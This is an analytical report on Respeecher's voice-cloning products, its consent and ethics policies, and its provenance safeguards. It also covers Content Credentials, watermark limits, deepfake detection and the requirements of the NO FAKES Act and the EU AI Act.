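# Respeecher's ethics policy, consent rules and safeguards against voice misuse

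## What Respeecher does and where its rules are written

Respeecher is a Ukrainian company that makes software for voice cloning, which means building a model that produces new speech in a particular person's voice. Alex Serdiuk, Dmytro Bielievtsov and Grant Reaber founded it in February 2018, according to *Our Story*, the history on its website. The World Economic Forum's *Respeecher* profile places the company in Kyiv. Customers of its online voice library, however, contract with Respeecher, Inc., a Delaware corporation, under the *Voice Marketplace Terms of Use* (2024).

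Respeecher became known for its work in film and television. It received a credit in December 2020 for the voice of young Luke Skywalker in *The Mandalorian*, and in June 2022 for the voice of James Earl Jones in *Obi-Wan Kenobi*. Its home page also lists the Hungarian pronunciation of Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones in *The Brutalist*, and the voice of the late Polish actor Miłogost Reczek in an expansion of the game *Cyberpunk 2077*. A living voice owner, the person whose voice the software copies, can agree to have an accent corrected, but somebody else has to decide for a voice owner who has died.

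### How one voice becomes another

Respeecher built its reputation on voice conversion, in which software makes a recorded performance sound like another speaker but keeps the performer's timing and emotion. The company calls this speech-to-speech.

*In Event of Moon Disaster*, a short film from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a good example of the process. In the film, Richard Nixon appears to read a speech he never gave, which his speechwriter William Safire prepared in 1969 in case the Apollo 11 astronauts died. According to Respeecher's *AI Voice Cloning Brings Nixon's Unheard Moon Disaster Speech to Life*, the engineers needed old recordings of Nixon's voice and a new recording of the script. MIT hired an actor to read it, stretching certain words and pausing for solemnity as Nixon did. A neural network then applied Nixon's timbre, the quality by which listeners tell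 one voice from another, to the actor's reading. The pace and gravity still came from the actor, which is why MIT wanted someone who could imitate Nixon's manner.

Respeecher describes its techniques as proprietary, but published research explains the general approach. Systems that learn a voice from few recordings usually have two parts, according to *Voice conversion with limited data and limitless data augmentations* (2022). An encoder reduces the performer's speech to its linguistic content, and a decoder renders that content in the target voice. If the encoder lets through traces of the performer's voice, and the engineers have trained the decoder on too much target speech, the decoder may rely on those traces. Listeners then hear the performer in the converted speech.

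Text-to-speech generates speech from written text, without a performer. Respeecher, a voice conversion company, criticized this rival method in an older, undated explanation. It said that text annotations can make a sentence sound sad or excited but cannot capture the detail of acting, and that dictionary-based systems struggle with unknown words and sounds that are not words. Respeecher has since worked on text-to-speech itself, including an updated model in April 2024, and now advertises the results as emotionally rich.

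Deceiving someone with voice conversion also requires a person willing to act the part, while text-to-speech requires only a script. A program can run through thousands of scripts without anyone speaking.

### Why a convincing clone is dangerous

People identify callers mostly by unconsciously recognising their voices, and a voice clone defeats that check. Making a clone no longer takes an archive of recordings. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026) describes clones built from a few seconds of recorded speech, which many people have already posted online.

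Fraud is the most obvious misuse of voice cloning. In a 2026 complaint about Speechify, another voice company, the Consumer Federation of America argues that voice cloning and text-to-speech have drastically lowered the barriers to fraud. It cites FBI figures for 2025, when older victims filed more than 201,000 complaints and reported over $7.7 billion in losses, with an average loss above $38,000. Those figures cover scams in general, so they don't show how much of the money went to callers with cloned voices.

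Political impersonation can do damage even when no money changes hands. Scientific American's *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster' Speech and an Information Ecosystem* describes how the media artists Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund worked with Respeecher and a video company, Canny AI, to make a deepfake as a demonstration. A deepfake is a synthetic recording that passes for a real one. In the film, President Nixon announces a disaster that never happened. Its makers explained the trick afterwards, which somebody faking a candidate's words before a vote would not do.

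Real-time voice conversion adds to the risk because it lets an impostor answer questions live. In late 2025, Respeecher's *FAQ* for its online library still listed real-time conversion as a separate product at a considerably higher price. By July 2026, Respeecher's *Speech-to-Speech* product page advertised real-time conversion for voice-over, virtual assistants and telehealth.

### What the company sells

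In March 2026, Respeecher's website menu listed "AI Voice Technology" for enterprises, the Voice Marketplace, and a newer product called Respeecher Space. For preventing misuse, the important distinction is between custom projects and self-service.

In a custom project, Respeecher's staff build a particular voice for a client such as a studio. The company has sold this work under the name AI Voice Lab. Engineers build the voice from source recordings and revise it with the client. Jacob Mosler, who worked on a series about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, says in a testimonial that they had hours of archive recordings to draw on. Customers who have recordings of a particular person and want to sound like that person must commission a custom project, on a custom plan and with the voice owner's permission. In late 2025, customers who wanted to clone their own voices also needed a custom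 project.

The Voice Marketplace, a self-service library of ready-made voices, opened in beta in July 2021. In April 2026 Respeecher advertised more than 40 of these voices, and also some celebrity voices. Customers can pay as they go, subscribe or take an enterprise plan, and can work inside Pro Tools, a program that sound editors use. Organisations with annual revenue above $1 million need a custom subscription to use the Marketplace commercially.

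Respeecher's *API Overview* describes how programmers can use the Marketplace from their own software through an application programming interface (API). The customer uploads a recording or types a text, optionally submits a sample of their own voice so that the system can measure its average pitch, picks a voice from the list, orders the conversion and downloads the file. There is no step for uploading someone else's voice as a target, or for anyone at Respeecher to read the script. In a custom project, the company can review the voice and the purpose before it starts work, whereas in the Marketplace it chooses the available voices in advance and the customer chooses the words.

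Respeecher Space offers a real-time text-to-speech API for interactive services such as automated phone agents. On a page live on 3 December 2026, Respeecher advertises speech that starts streaming in under 200 milliseconds, for $2 per 60,000 characters, or roughly $2 an hour. The company says it licenses the voices from real people, who together receive at least 25% of the revenue. In July 2026, LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, listed Respeecher models for English, Ukrainian, Swedish, Brazilian Portuguese, German and Arabic.

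Respeecher has not always updated its pages when its products changed. In its Marketplace FAQ of late 2025, the company limited API access to custom plans. By mid-2026, customers could generate a key from their account page, and API Evangelist's *Respeecher*, an outside profile from July 2026, lists two self-service APIs, one for the Marketplace and one for Space. The published rules may also be out of date, since several appear on undated pages.

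### Promises and contracts

Respeecher has set out its rules in at least five places. Its *Ethics & Public Policies* is the main public statement. Shorter sets of principles appear in the company history and in the case study on the Nixon film. The binding rules are in the Marketplace terms and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), a list of forbidden uses that forms part of customers' contracts.

| Text | Date | Whom it binds | Standing |
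|---|---|---|---|
| Respeecher's ethics page | Undated; wording as of December 2025 | Nobody by contract; Respeecher describes its own conduct | Public promise |
| Respeecher's "About" principles | Undated; wording as of February 2026 | Nobody by contract; Respeecher describes its own conduct | Public promise |
| Respeecher's Nixon rules | Undated, after September 2021; online in November 2026 | Nobody by contract; meant for Respeecher and its clients | Public promise |
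| Respeecher's use policy | Modified 1 September 2026 | Customers of Respeecher, Inc. | Part of a contract |
| Respeecher's Marketplace terms | Effective 17 July 2024 | Marketplace customers and Respeecher, Inc. | Contract |

A customer accepts the Marketplace terms by ticking a box or by using the service. Those terms incorporate the use policy "as may be amended from time to time", so the 2026 policy applies under an agreement from 2024. The policy also applies to customers of the newer product through the Respeecher Space Terms of Use, and to studio clients through whatever written agreement they sign. Respeecher can amend the policy at any time, and changes to the Marketplace terms take effect when the company posts them.

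Most of the duties in these contracts fall on the customer. Customers promise not to defraud, impersonate or deceive, and Respeecher keeps a right to act if they do. A voice owner is not a party to either contract, so any contractual claim by the owner would have to rest on a separate agreement with Respeecher. The company describes this kind of agreement on its ethics page as a mutually signed document for every voice it replicates.

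In its public promises, Respeecher describes its own behaviour and goes further than it does in its contracts, but no customer or voice owner has signed anything that makes the wording enforceable. Anna Bulakh, who has served as the company's head of ethics, acknowledged this in *Respeecher's Commitment to Ethical Voice Cloning* (2023), where she described consent forms and trusted clients as "guidelines based on an honor system". Respeecher can also easily rewrite a promise on its website. Its current "About" principles give Richard Nixon as the example of a politician whose voice it may use without deception, while an older copy of its *Our Story* page also named Barack Obama.

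The Nixon case study lists seven rules, the most concrete that Respeecher has made public. They include banning any use that people could interpret as deceptive, requiring written consent from voice owners, working only with trusted clients, and not offering a public API for creating new voices. The APIs now on sale are compatible with that last rule, at least according to their documented steps, because they let customers use existing voices. Another rule mentions watermarking technology that the company was still developing when the case study was written.

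Respeecher has also described its practices to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose guidelines on synthetic media it signed up to in February 2023. The Partnership published this account as *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse*. In it, the company describes how it handles consent, moderation and disclosure, but the document adds no obligation towards customers or voice owners.

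### The five principles

The ethics page opens with what the company calls its manifesto, a general declaration that it develops voice cloning ethically and respectfully. The page then lists five principles.

Respeecher's transparency pledge covers its ethical principles, the foundations of its technology and its training data. For its moderation policies, the company refers readers to the Marketplace terms, which offer fairly little detail. They allow the company to listen to users' recordings and suspend accounts, and they refer to the use policy.

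Respeecher makes its firmest commitments under "Trust." It writes that it seeks explicit consent from voice owners for every project, assesses each project's impact, and puts doubts about a project's aims ahead of profit. An outsider with access to the signed agreements could in principle check the consent claim, but would find it much harder to establish how often the company has turned down paying work.

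Respeecher uses "accountability" to refer to its standards on permission, likeness, copyright and content moderation, which it says it applies to both the Marketplace and custom projects. The page includes no criteria for judging whether the company has breached these standards, and it names no body that holds the company accountable.

Partnership and leadership concern Respeecher's role in its industry and do not restrict what it may do with a voice. Partnership means working with other firms, policymakers and regulators on common guidelines. Leadership covers public education, conference talks and cooperation with voice actors.

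The company lists three working rules below its principles. Every replication requires explicit permission, the company uses client data only to train voice models, and users are responsible for what they do with the technology. The last rule is consistent with the contracts, which make the customer responsible for all activity on the account.

### Who is responsible for ethics

In an older, undated copy of its *Ethics & Public Policies*, Respeecher introduced Anna Bulakh as Head of Ethics and Partnerships, with a background in security and defence policy, and credited her with keeping its technology and practices in line with its principles. She described the role in similar terms on her Respeecher author page, *Anna Bulakh*, as it stood in November 2024.

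By December 2025, Respeecher had removed Bulakh's name from its ethics page, which now mentions an ethics team without naming its head or members. Her author box in *Ethics in AI Making Voice Cloning Safe* still gave her title in February 2026, but author boxes on old blog posts are often out of date. She may have left the post, or the company may have stopped publicly naming who holds it. The current ethics page gives voice owners with complaints a contact form but no named contact. The use policy is no more specific. It says Respeecher decides "in its sole discretion, acting reasonably" whether a customer has complied, and it directs customers who are unsure about a planned use to the general support address.

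## Whose voice may be cloned and how projects are vetted

Respeecher's rules clearly require living actors and private people to consent before anyone clones their voices. The rules conflict on politicians' voices and leave much unspecified when the voice owner has died.

### The wording of the rules

On its ethics page, Respeecher requires explicit permission for "all voice replications", secured through a mutually signed agreement, and lists no exceptions. On its "About" page, Respeecher promises never to use the voice of a private person or an actor without permission, but it allows "non-deceptive use" of the voices of historical figures and politicians like Richard Nixon.

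The use policy that binds customers is stricter about famous people. It forbids reproducing the voice of a public figure, celebrity or politician for any purpose, even satire, without "prior written authorization from such individual and from Respeecher".

Respeecher's "About" principles rule out using a voice without permission where this could affect the person's privacy or ability to make a living. Nixon died in 1994, so using his voice cannot affect his ability to make a living. This reasoning is much weaker for Barack Obama, whom the company named alongside Nixon in an older copy of the page, because he is alive and has recorded his own audiobooks.

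Respeecher is franker in its *Voice Cloning F.A.Q*, an undated page for all its customers. It writes there that in "a handful of cases" it used the voices of historical figures such as Nixon and Obama without permission, to show what the technology could do and without deceiving anyone. It says it will listen to new requests of this kind but is "generally not open" to them. The page also covers pay-as-you-go pricing, which Respeecher introduced in August 2024, so the company has edited at least part of it since then.

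Elsewhere in the same FAQ, Respeecher says that using cloned voices without permission is illegal. Taken literally, that would make its own work with Nixon's and Obama's voices illegal. The company is more accurate in the FAQ's preceding sentence, where it writes that legality depends on jurisdiction and consent.

### Whether the rules fit together

These texts can be reconciled if the "About" principles cover Respeecher's own projects and the use policy covers its customers. Some of the wording supports this, since the company writes "we will never use" about itself and addresses the policy to "you". On this reading, Respeecher may decide to recreate a president's voice, but a customer may not do so alone.

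But Respeecher rarely makes anything for itself. It made the Nixon voice for a team at MIT, and "we do allow" is an odd way for a company to describe its own conduct. The use policy also applies to studio clients through their written agreements. Under such an agreement today, MIT would need either Nixon's authorization, which nobody can obtain, or a waiver from Respeecher. The ethics page covers all replications, including any that Respeecher makes for itself.

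A change of practice over time explains the texts better. The Nixon film was first shown in 2019, and the FAQ suggests that Respeecher has since become reluctant to do something similar. The ethics page and the use policy would then describe current practice, and the exception for politicians would be left over from earlier practice. But Respeecher still had that exception online in February 2026, on a page whose timeline it had updated to June 2025, so a client proposing another honest Nixon film could fairly quote it.

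The table applies the three texts to four kinds of voice owner.

| Voice owner | Respeecher's ethics page | Respeecher's "About" principles | Respeecher's use policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living actor | Explicit permission in a signed agreement | Permission | If famous, written authorization from the actor and from Respeecher; otherwise the actor's written permission |
| Private person | Explicit permission in a signed agreement | Permission | The person's written permission |
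| Dead actor | Explicit permission, with no indication of who gives it | Permission, with no indication of who gives it | If famous, authorization from "such individual", which is impossible if taken literally |
| Dead president | Explicit permission, with no indication of who gives it | No permission needed if the use is not deceptive | Authorization from "such individual", which is impossible if taken literally |

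The use policy has no clause specifically about cloning a private person. The entry in the table is based on the policy's ban on impersonating anyone "without their written permission". Later, in the content standards, Respeecher bans material that impersonates any person, with no exception for permission. It presumably does not mean this literally, since its business is licensed imitation.

Respeecher writes in its FAQ that it can mix existing voices, but it does not say in any of the three texts whether everyone whose voice is used in the mix has to agree.

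### Who can consent for the dead

Respeecher explains in its sales material, rather than in its rules, who can consent on behalf of a voice owner who has died. On its page for custom projects, *AI Voice Lab*, the company promises to get explicit consent from "the voice owner or the estate" for every voice it creates. In its FAQ, it explains that estates or families usually represent well-known people who have died, and that libraries sometimes represent American presidents. The client approaches whoever handles the estate and gets written consent for each project.

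These representatives may disagree. An executor might want the licence fee, while the children might not want their father's voice cloned. Respeecher recommends getting permission from the family or relatives, and it would consult lawyers in doubtful cases. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whose refusal counts when the representatives disagree.

It is also hard to reconcile with the use policy. If "such individual" means only the person whose voice it is, customers can never reproduce a dead celebrity's voice, even with the heirs' consent. A looser reading would let an estate sign on the person's behalf. Respeecher probably intends this, because it advertises reviving dead celebrities' voices and displays the names of Orson Welles and Chris Farley on its page for voice talent. Adding "or that person's estate" to the policy would remove the doubt.

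The series about Wilt Chamberlain, who died in 1999, shows how an estate can take part. Jacob Mosler describes the process in his testimonial on Respeecher's custom projects page. The Chamberlain estate authorized the three-hour documentary, an actor performed passages from Chamberlain's own books, and Respeecher converted the performance into Chamberlain's voice. The production team then played the finished narration to the family, who approved it unanimously. Mosler calls this "a huge relief", which suggests that the family could still have objected then. He doesn't mention whether the estate had agreed at the outset to a cloned voice or only to the series.

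### Permission in three well-known projects

Respeecher says it had no permission to clone Richard Nixon's voice for *In Event of Moon Disaster*. Neither Respeecher's case study nor Scientific American's account mentions any contact with Nixon's estate, family or presidential library. The engineers trained their system on his many televised appearances from the White House, so they had no practical need to ask anyone for recordings.

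Respeecher's defence that the film did not deceive depends heavily on the setting. Someone who came across only the speech, without the makers' explanation of how they had faked it, could easily take it for real. The "About" principles ban deceptive uses, while the case study sets a stricter rule, banning uses that people could interpret as deceptive. The film easily complies with the first ban, but a clip from it might violate the second.

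The company has not distanced itself from the project and still displays praise from Halsey Burgund, one of the film's directors, on the page where it promises consent for every voice.

James Earl Jones is a much easier case because he could decide for himself what should happen to his voice after he stopped performing. Respeecher built Darth Vader's voice for *Obi-Wan Kenobi* from archive recordings of Jones in earlier *Star Wars* productions. Jones signed an agreement authorizing Lucasfilm, the studio that makes *Star Wars*, to use his voice this way in future productions, and he stepped back from the role in 2022. He died in 2024, but because of the agreement, the studio doesn't have to guess what he would have wanted.

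That agreement is between the actor and the studio, and neither has published its terms. Outsiders can't tell whether Jones could veto particular lines, whether the permission ever expires, or what, if anything, he signed with Respeecher.

Miłogost Reczek, who voiced Viktor Vektor in the Polish version of *Cyberpunk 2077*, could not make such an arrangement because he died in 2021, before the game's expansion, *Phantom Liberty*, came out. In October 2023 the studio, CD Projekt, announced that it had used Respeecher to recreate his voice with his family's permission. The project fits Respeecher's promise about actors if a family may give permission for a dead relative. The evidence that the family agreed is the studio's statement, which is weaker than a signed document but stronger than any evidence of permission for the Nixon project.

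### How Respeecher vets custom projects

Respeecher does most of its vetting before the engineers start. Besides its rules on written consent and trusted clients, Respeecher writes in its FAQ that it approves only projects that meet its "strict standards". A delivery team also checks the client's recordings for clean, isolated speech that covers the emotional range of the finished lines. The company won't commit to a project until this check is done.

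Respeecher evaluates recordings for quality, which doesn't show whether the client has permission to use the voice. But it does mean that an employee knows whose voice the client wants before the company accepts the job. Respeecher reports more than 500 completed projects in over eight years, or roughly sixty a year. At that rate, staff could plausibly consider each project individually, which would be impossible for a service with thousands of new voices a day.

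Respeecher does not define a trusted client or spell out its strict standards in any of these texts. Neither a studio whose proposal the company rejected nor a voice owner who should have been protected could look up the rule that applied to them.

The client also collects the consent. Bulakh (2024) explained in *Ethics in AI* that Respeecher trains the voice model but does not own the voice, so the project owner "must provide permission". Respeecher does not name the parties to the "mutually signed agreement" on its ethics page. If only the client and the voice owner sign it, the voice owner may have no contract with Respeecher.

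Relying on the client is reasonable with Lucasfilm, which has lawyers and a reputation to lose, but riskier with a small production company that Respeecher has never worked with. In its published rules, Respeecher does not explain how it verifies signatures or whether its staff ever contact the voice owner directly. Bulakh's earlier phrase, "an honor system", seems accurate for this part of the process.

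Bulakh says Respeecher lets voice owners withdraw from a project and makes alternative arrangements when they do. She does not explain what happens after a withdrawal to a trained model or to a film already in cinemas. The promise is most useful before a studio has built scenes around the voice. She adds that the company helps project owners and voice owners negotiate fair payment.

### Whether customers can clone voices themselves

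The Marketplace needs less vetting of this kind because its voices are ready-made. Bulakh (2024) stated in *Respeecher Implements Content Credentials for Voice Marketplace to Combat Synthetic Speech Misuse* that the company "doesn't permit user-defined voices".

Neither self-service product appears to let users clone a voice of their choice yet. Respeecher asks Respeecher Space customers who need customized voices to get in touch. API Evangelist's July 2026 profile also places custom cloning in the AI Voice Lab, outside the self-service interfaces. A fraudster with a recording of someone's voice therefore has nowhere to upload it as a target voice, which protects that person better than a contract clause the fraudster would ignore.

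The restriction disadvantages people with harmless reasons for cloning a voice. Someone who is losing their speech to a disease such as ALS may want to preserve their own voice. In its FAQ, Respeecher describes this as one of the technology's most valuable uses but says it does not yet offer a finished product for patients.

Respeecher says it requires a custom plan even from customers who want to clone their own voices because training a new model takes more time and resources than an ordinary conversion. The company thinks standard plans might include the feature as the technology improves, which would remove this barrier. Its rule against a public API for creating voices would still stop customers from automating the process, but would not obviously rule out an upload button on the website. If Respeecher added one, it would need a way to tell a customer's own voice from a stolen recording.

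Professional performers already have other ways to have their voices cloned, including the Voice Talents program that Respeecher started on its Marketplace in November 2024. On its page for voice actors and celebrities, the company offers to clone their voices, lets them set their own prices and promises them control over who uses the result. The voice actor Bev Standing writes in a testimonial that working with Respeecher gave her payment, a chance to consent and control over where her voice appears.

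Voice123, a hiring site for voice actors, made a similar offer in *Let your voice work while you rest*. It invited its members to train a model of their own voice with Respeecher before the technology became available to others. The model could then record auditions or complete whole orders while the actor rested.

When applicants clone their own voices, proving consent means proving their identity. Respeecher's consent rules do not describe an identity check, and a working actor with public credits is easier to verify than a stranger.

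### The NO FAKES Act

In August 2024 the company endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress that would turn much of Respeecher's consent policy into law. According to Khimiak's summary for the company, *Respeecher Endorses the NO FAKES Act* (2024), the bill would give each person the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or likeness. People could license this property right during their lives and leave it to their heirs. Alex Serdiuk, Respeecher's chief executive, repeated in response to the bill that the company insists on explicit consent.

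An inheritable right would identify someone with legal authority to agree or refuse on behalf of the dead, which Respeecher's use policy does not do. The endorsement of this right is hard to reconcile with the company's exception for politicians, because Khimiak described the right as belonging to every individual. The endorsement also suits Respeecher commercially, because the company already advertises consent and would lose little from a law that requires it, while competitors with looser rules would have to change.

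Lawmakers introduced revised versions of the bill in both chambers in May 2026, with more protection for free speech and exemptions for libraries, archives and research institutions, according to Rep. Salazar's office. Whether these changes would cover a university's Nixon film depends on the exact wording.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reported in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took it to the Senate floor on 30 September, where Texas Republican Ted Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

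## Watermarks, signed metadata and deepfake detection

Respeecher checks consent before it builds a voice. Once a customer has downloaded the audio, listeners need a way to tell that it is synthetic.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the sound itself, so it can survive being copied into a new file. Signed metadata is a record attached to the file, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes. Detection software analyzes the speech alone, so it is the only one of these techniques that can work against a fraudster whose tools add no watermark or signed metadata.

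| Technique | What the maker must do | What the checker needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Add the signal to the audio | The matching detector | The sound probably came from a system that adds this mark |
| Signed metadata | Attach a record and sign it | The file with its record intact, and verification software | The signer issued exactly this file |
| Detection | Nothing | The recording and a trained detector | The speech resembles synthetic speech the detector has learned from |

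A negative result from any of them doesn't prove that a recording is genuine.

### Whether Respeecher watermarks its audio

In a typical audio watermark, one program embeds a string of bits that listeners can't hear, and another program reads the bits back (Wen and Innuganti, 2025).

Respeecher's statements about its own watermark are hard to reconcile. In February 2021, Reaber wrote in *Respeecher Interviewed in LinkedIn Course ‘Understanding the Impact of Deepfake Videos’* that "we also choose to watermark our audio". But in the Nixon case study, written after September 2021, Respeecher said it was still developing a watermark that would let it recognise its own audio even when mixed with other sounds. In *Addressing Misinformation*, an undated page from after May 2023, the company says it is "exploring" inaudible watermarks. In February 2024, Bulakh called the problem of hiding watermarks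 in audio and video without damaging the signal "largely unresolved".

Respeecher may have had a simple watermark in 2021 and then started developing a more robust one. That would explain the first two statements, but not why the company was still exploring the idea two years later.

Two other texts seem to suggest that Respeecher has a working watermark, but neither is strong evidence. An older copy of Respeecher's *Ethics & Public Policies* says the company verifies the origin of content "with metadata and audio watermarks". This appears in a description of a partnership on metadata, so the writer may have used "watermarks" loosely. Since September 2026, Respeecher's contract has forbidden customers to remove or disable any watermarks in its services. The clause covers watermarks "or other mechanisms" for establishing provenance, so it would make sense even if Respeecher used only metadata.

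These statements suggest that the Marketplace had no inaudible watermark in early 2024, but they don't establish whether Respeecher watermarks anything today. There appears to be no public technical description of a Respeecher watermark, no public detector and no independent test. A company can have a good reason to keep its detector private, since a forger could use a public one to check whether they had removed the watermark. But a journalist with a suspicious clip would then have to ask Respeecher to check it for the watermark.

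Respeecher's rival ElevenLabs has been more specific. In June 2026 it adopted SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark, according to Sood's *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID* (2026).

Even in regular use, a watermark would be more useful for tracing careless reposts than for catching a determined forger. In *Productionizing Audio Watermarking for Short-Form Video*, Kokkinis, Koutsaidis and colleagues found at Meta that mixing the mark in more strongly raised detection accuracy from 73.5% to 99.5%, with almost no change in a standard measure of audio quality. Deliberate removal is a more serious problem than missed detection. O’Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* that existing methods, which add the mark after the speech has been generated, are vulnerable to it.

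### How Content Credentials work in the Marketplace

Respeecher has documented its signed metadata much better. The Marketplace attaches Content Credentials, which follow an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Respeecher built this with free software from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, and Dmytro Bielievtsov presented the result at a joint event on 24 May 2023. The process has four steps:

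1. The customer orders a conversion, and Respeecher's server generates the audio.
2. The server attaches a record stating that Respeecher changed the voice. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of the audio and signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key.
3. The customer downloads the audio and the signed record as one file.
4. A recipient opens the file in verification software, which computes the fingerprint again, compares it with the signed one and checks whose key made the signature.

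The recipient also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to Respeecher. GlobalSign, a certificate authority, vouches that it does. Bulakh writes that GlobalSign signs the credentials with its own key. More commonly, the authority signs a certificate for the company, whose server then signs each file.

As of February 2024, the record named Respeecher but not the customer. Bulakh said the company planned to let customers add their own names to claim authorship. Because this would be optional, fraudsters could presumably remain unnamed.

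Respeecher describes this process only for Marketplace downloads. Respeecher Space streams speech into phone calls and similar services, so a person who answers the phone has no file to check for a signature.

### Following one clip

Suppose a customer uses a Marketplace voice to make a message from a fictional bank manager, and emails the downloaded file to a reporter. The reporter's software finds a valid signature, which is strong evidence that Respeecher's server produced exactly this file and that the voice is synthetic. The reporter still doesn't know who wrote the script, whether the bank exists, or whether the customer had permission to use anyone's name.

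Suppose the customer changes the name of the target voice in the record, or trims two seconds of silence with an ordinary audio editor. The fingerprint or the signature no longer matches, and the software reports a broken credential. The reporter can tell that something changed after Respeecher signed the file, but not from the failure alone whether the change was deceptive or routine. Editing programs that support C2PA can avoid this problem by adding a signed record of the edit.

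Finally, the customer posts the clip on a social network that compresses uploads and discards their metadata. Somebody else downloads that copy and sends it to the reporter, whose software finds no credential. The missing credential proves nothing about the clip's origin, because a genuine voicemail usually wouldn't have one either.

Bulakh writes that consumers receive an alert if someone tampers with the metadata or removes it. Software can detect tampering, but after a clean removal it has nothing left to compare. She is right that altering the record without breaking the signature is "virtually impossible", but a deceiver doesn't have to alter it if uploading the file strips it out. Respeecher concedes part of this on its misinformation page, where it acknowledges "the challenges presented by overwritten metadata".

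### Whether a missing credential is suspicious

Bulakh's larger claim is that content without credentials "will naturally raise suspicions regarding its authenticity". An invented example shows when this would be reasonable.

Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 recordings are genuine and 100 are fake. If only 5% of the genuine recordings carry credentials, 9,405 of them have none. If every fake also lacks credentials, an assumption that favors Respeecher's argument, then 9,505 recordings have no credentials and 100 of those are fake. A missing credential therefore barely raises the chance that a recording is fake, from 1% to about 1.05%.

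If 95% of the genuine recordings carried credentials, only 495 would lack them. The 100 fakes would then make up about 17% of the recordings without credentials, so it would be sensible to be suspicious of a recording that had none.

This change depends mostly on people who record real speech, so Respeecher can't bring it about alone. Phones, recorders, editing programs and social networks would have to create or preserve credentials. Bielievtsov compared C2PA to browsers flagging unsigned web pages as suspicious. Those warnings are useful because most legitimate websites now have certificates, whereas most voice messages carry no credentials. Bulakh accepted that platforms such as Meta and news websites would have to take part, so her claim is better read as a forecast.

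She also mentioned storing the metadata in the cloud as a partial remedy. If uploading a clip stripped its metadata, a checker could look for the original record online. The checker would need a way to match the altered audio to that record, such as a watermark or a fingerprint that still works after compression.

### Detecting speech without a mark

According to *AudioMarkNet*, by Zong, Chow and colleagues, people can no longer reliably tell deepfakes from real recordings. That leaves software to check unmarked clips. Engineers train a detector on many examples of real and synthetic speech, and it estimates which kind a new recording resembles.

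In 2021, Reaber listed developing such detectors as part of Respeecher's mission, including detectors for speech the company had not watermarked itself. Respeecher does not appear to have released a detection product since. In August 2024, according to its own timeline, it became a partner of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection to banks and other organisations. Colman explains in *Reality Defender Partners With Respeecher to Fight Audio Deepfakes* that Respeecher gives his company access to its speech models, and that Reality Defender uses their output to train its detectors.

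This is a sensible contribution, since a detector usually does best on the kinds of speech it was trained on. The detector may also catch Respeecher audio that has lost its metadata. The contribution helps less against other systems, although Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection firms buy, build and buddy-up to combat growing threat* reports that Reality Defender has also worked with ElevenLabs. Colman promises reliable real-time detection but gives no accuracy figures, and neither company appears to have published any for Respeecher's voices.

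Respeecher also says on its ethics page that it belongs to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, launched the group in March 2023 to connect journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Its members analyse difficult clips and give a timely assessment, according to WITNESS's *Expression of interest*. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the pilot drew on about 40 research and commercial experts. Respeecher's membership seems plausible, but WITNESS does not appear to have confirmed it publicly, and there appears to be no account of which cases the company has worked on.

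In 36% of the cases the group analysed, some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give reliable results, for reasons including heavy compression and a lack of representative training data. That figure covers difficult cases and isn't specific to audio, so it shouldn't be taken as an error rate for voice detectors. Shirin Anlen, who manages the project, told GIJN that audio fakes seem to be both the easiest to make and the hardest to detect.

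WITNESS (2025) reports that detectors are highly accurate on clips with clear speech and no background noise, but less accurate on poor recordings, layered manipulation and a variety of languages. A scam call over a bad phone line is much closer to a poor recording than to a clear clip.

### What European law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission says the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

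The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that entered the market on or after that date, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the deadline to 2 December 2026 for providers of older systems. That extension has now ended, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

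The Act also covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU, so Respeecher's Delaware registration would not exempt it. The Marketplace and Respeecher Space were on the company's website before August 2026, so both could benefit from the extension, but they must comply now if Respeecher offers them in the EU.

Reed Smith's *Always read the label* notes exceptions for systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Voice conversion doesn't fit these exceptions neatly. A studio could argue that correcting a few Hungarian vowels in an actor's own voice is editing. That argument is much weaker when the software replaces one speaker's voice with another's, even though every word stays the same.

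A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. According to DLA Piper (2026), the code says that no single marking technique is currently sufficient for content that may spread online, so providers should normally use at least two. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, identifies the two as digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and says that only C2PA meets the description of the signed metadata. Respeecher's Marketplace already had signed metadata in 2023, but the company has never publicly documented a watermark.

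Providers may choose other methods, but they must then show national authorities that those methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026.

### What customers must disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required that organisations label the deepfakes they publish and that people be told when they are dealing with an interactive AI system, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The extension to December did not apply to these duties.

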